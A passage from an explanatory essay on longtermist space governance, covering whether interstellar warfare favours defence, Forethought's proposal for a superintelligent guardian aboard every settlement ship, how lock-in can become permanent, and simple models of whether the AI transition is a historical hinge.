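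A prepared civilization would spread its people among billions of moving habitats and keep backups of everything important. Wiblin concludes that an attacker would almost certainly use more resources than it could gain, so each galaxy would probably stay with whoever settled it first. An attacker that hated its enemy for ideological reasons might still fight.

The unsigned critique *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* lists nine objections to Millidge's reasoning, though it accepts that his conclusion is probably right for war between galaxies. One objection is that laser beams spread. The radius of the spot is about 1.22 × λ × L/D, where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the mirror. At a wavelength of one micrometer, a mirror 1,000 kilometers wide would produce a spot in Andromeda with a radius of 29 million kilometers, far larger than the few hundred kilometers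 Millidge had imagined.

Even if all 10^35 watts were spread over that larger spot, the Earth would still receive enough energy to destroy it within hours. The critique also overstates the size of mirror an attacker would need. Its figure of 10^14 to 10^15 meters fits wavelengths of about a millimeter to a centimeter. At a wavelength of one micrometer and a spot radius of 300 kilometers, the same formula gives a mirror size of about 10^11 meters, roughly two thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

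Another objection is that deflecting projectiles takes a lot of energy. The critic estimates that pushing a billion-kilogram projectile aside in the last light-hour of its flight would take about 10^20 joules, roughly a fifth of the energy people now use in a year. But launching it at 90 percent of light speed takes over 10^26 joules, about a million times as much. Even on the critic's figures, the defender has an enormous advantage if it can find the projectile in time.

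The critique rejects Millidge's suggestion that habitats could shelter behind black holes, because a black hole's gravity would focus some of the light behind it. It also points out that spreading habitats out doesn't hide their heat. An attacker may be able to locate the habitats by their heat, but the heat doesn't reveal where they will be millions of years later.

Its most important objection is that Millidge assumes two equally advanced and well-prepared sides. A young colony with all its industry around one star would be much easier to destroy, and many colonies would be young in the first centuries after the AI transition.

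Distance matters even more, because the earliest rivals would live around neighboring stars, not in separate galaxies.

| | Neighboring star (4.2 light-years) | Andromeda (2.5 million light-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the attacker's information when a laser hits | 8.4 years | 5 million years |
| Radius of the spot from a 1,000 km mirror | 50 km | 29 million km |
| Distance a target moves off its expected path after changing speed by 1 meter per second | 265,000 km | 160 billion km |
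| Longest warning of a projectile at 90 percent of light speed | 5.6 months | 280,000 years |

(The third row ignores gravity, and the second assumes a wavelength of one micrometer.)

Moving habitats could still dodge lasers from a neighboring star, but planets couldn't, and the warning time would fall from hundreds of thousands of years to months. So the case for peace between galaxies doesn't establish peace between star systems. MacAskill claims that star systems might stay with their first owners forever, but he explicitly makes this conditional on defense having a strong advantage over attack.

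If that condition holds, the initial division of space matters a great deal. Stars might go to whoever arrives first, to the highest bidder, or to groups chosen by an agreed rule. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could launch small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and every galaxy within reach. The division could therefore happen soon after the AI transition, even though the spacecraft would take millions of years to arrive.

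### A guardian on every ship

Secure borders can protect each power from conquest, but they may not protect the rest of the universe from what that power does within its own territory. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes three dangers. A settlement might waste resources in a race to claim more, create suffering on an enormous scale, or do something that destroys everyone else.

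One speculative example of the last danger is false vacuum decay. If empty space isn't in its most stable state, a sufficiently powerful experiment might start a change that spreads at the speed of light and destroys all matter in its path. Physicists don't know whether this is possible. If it happened, nobody could punish the people responsible, and strong borders would offer no protection.

Forethought argues that some failure is nearly inevitable among billions of galaxies that each contain millions of settled star systems, all slowly diverging. A billion galaxies with a million settled systems each would contain 10^15 in total. If each system had a one-in-a-trillion chance of ever going disastrously wrong, about a thousand would. Even if the chance were one in 10^15, the probability of at least one failure would be 63 percent.

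The argument depends on the settlements failing independently and on the feared disaster being physically possible. If all the settlements run on stable copies of the same careful AI, they may diverge little. The kind of failure also matters. One cruel settlement among 10^15 would be terrible for its victims but wouldn't by itself remove most of the future's value, whereas one settlement that triggered vacuum decay might.

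Forethought's solution develops an idea that the AI Futures Project mentioned in its space governance plans. Every spacecraft leaving the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent guardian. The guardian is named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state," which protects people and their property and does little else.

- The guardian stays more powerful than anyone in the new settlement. It monitors large industry and new AI systems to make sure that none can interfere with it.
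- It blocks attempts to destroy the universe, cause suffering on an astronomical scale or seize other settlements' resources.
- It lets new ships leave only if they carry a copy of the guardian and obey limits on wasteful racing.
- It accepts new rules from legitimate authorities, such as a vote by all settlements, and warnings about newly discovered dangers.

Otherwise, people in each settlement could govern themselves. The guardian could also enforce contracts if both sides asked it to. Without a guardian, a person on Earth who made a bargain with someone in Andromeda might honor it for over two million years before learning that the other person had cheated.

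The same distances limit the guardian. News that someone had found a new way to destroy the universe would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and somebody there might discover it in the meantime. This is one reason Forethought suggests waiting until technology is nearly mature before sending ships, so that the first guardians already know what to prevent.

Forethought worries that a flaw shared by every guardian could ruin every settlement at once. Using different designs avoids this but makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. If each design has a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw, using a single design leaves a 1 percent chance that all guardians fail. With a hundred independent designs, the chance that at least one fails is 63 percent. Variety helps if a failure harms only the settlements that use the flawed design, but makes things worse if one failure anywhere can destroy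 everything.

Bad rules might also become permanent. A code that is too broad or too hard to change could stop moral progress, but dangerous groups could evade one that is too narrow or rewrite one that is too easy to change. The guardian would need extensive surveillance, which some people would consider a serious loss in itself. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without very strong guarantees that the guardian would enforce only the narrow code.

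The guardians could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe has carried galaxies too far apart to affect one another. A disaster in one galaxy could not then spread to the others, though nobody outside that galaxy could prevent suffering there.

This plan still needs a treaty or a dominant power to make sure that the first ships all carry guardians, and any agreement has to be reached before anyone can launch. A single group that launches without a guardian could found a civilization outside the system.

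### How a temporary arrangement becomes permanent

*Lock-in* is an event after which the range of likely long-run outcomes for some important feature of the world is much smaller. This is close to the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, which MacAskill considers the best available. The feature can keep changing after lock-in. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its government might change a great deal over the next thousand years, but the long-run future could still depend heavily on which country had won.

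Lock-in can also happen without anyone imposing a plan. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of many independent groups sending settlers into space in different directions. Once the ships are far enough apart, no later government can bring them all under one set of rules, so the lack of an agreement becomes permanent.

MacAskill describes how a short period of control can grow into a very long one. A government that is secure for ten years might use them to become secure for another 20, then use those to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. (The term echoes "longevity escape velocity," the idea that medicine might extend people's lives faster than they age.)

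The risk of failure has to fall as the periods get longer. If each period carried a 5 percent risk of losing power, the government would have a 60 percent chance of lasting ten periods, or about 10,000 years, but it would eventually lose power. If the risk started at 5 percent and halved with each period, the government would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting forever.

The outcome might therefore be decided before anyone has the technology for permanent control. MacAskill thinks the founders of the United States might turn out to have shaped the very long-run future. Their constitution has preserved some liberal values for more than two centuries. If the country leads in AI and builds those values into AI-enforced institutions, the values might last indefinitely.

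Other technologies could help values persist. Leaders might live much longer, or edit their own minds so that no evidence could change a favored belief. Longer lives may not help much, though. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that ending aging would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. Most of a dictator's security would have to come from something else, such as an army of loyal AI systems.

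MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. He thinks less than half of this fall will come from the risks of human extinction and AI takeover, and the rest from events such as the creation of AI-enforced institutions and the division of space. He based the estimate on judgment rather than a model.

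Reducing the variance by a third would reduce the typical distance between the average outcome and the actual one by only about 18 percent, because that distance is the square root of the variance. On MacAskill's estimate, most of what determines the future's value would still be undecided in 2100.

Whether this makes this century a unique turning point depends on how quickly later centuries remove the remaining variance. If each one also removes a third of what is left, the next removes 22 percent of the original variance and the one after that 15 percent, so this century would be the most important, but not by much. If the remaining two thirds is instead spread evenly over 10,000 centuries, this century is 5,000 times as important as any one of them.

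### A hinge that comes before most of the conflict

The AI transition could be a turning point even if conflict continues long afterward, because it might determine how dangerous that conflict will be. Suppose the surviving powers either sign an enforceable treaty, after which the hazard is 0.01 percent per century, or enter a standoff with a hazard of 1 percent per century. The future is then worth, on average, 10,000 centuries with the treaty and 100 with the standoff.

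If nobody can leave the standoff later, raising the chance of a treaty by one percentage point during the transition adds 99 centuries of expected value. People who live during the standoff would add only a tenth of a century by cutting the hazard in their own century by a tenth. The critic of the hinge claim would be right that the danger continues, but the best chance to reduce it would have been during the transition.

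The result is very different if later people can still sign the treaty. Suppose each century of the standoff has a 5 percent chance of ending in a treaty and still has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. The future is then worth about 8,350 centuries even if the transition ends in a standoff. Raising the chance of a treaty by one percentage point during the transition adds only about 16 centuries, about the same as raising it by one point in any later century of the standoff. The transition would have no special influence unless people could change more during it than later.

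Settlement could also come in stages. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could resist every kind of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. An early treaty might greatly reduce the risk of destruction by preventing war, and also stop anyone from seizing permanent control. Later generations could then take centuries to decide what to do with the stars and which values should shape the future.

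Without an early agreement that stops anyone from leaving for the stars, it may be hard to let later generations decide how to divide them. If twenty powers could each launch ships to the stars, and each had a 1 percent chance per decade of doing so without the others' consent, the chance that at least one would launch within a century would be 87 percent. Under strong defense dominance, the others might never be able to take back what it claimed.
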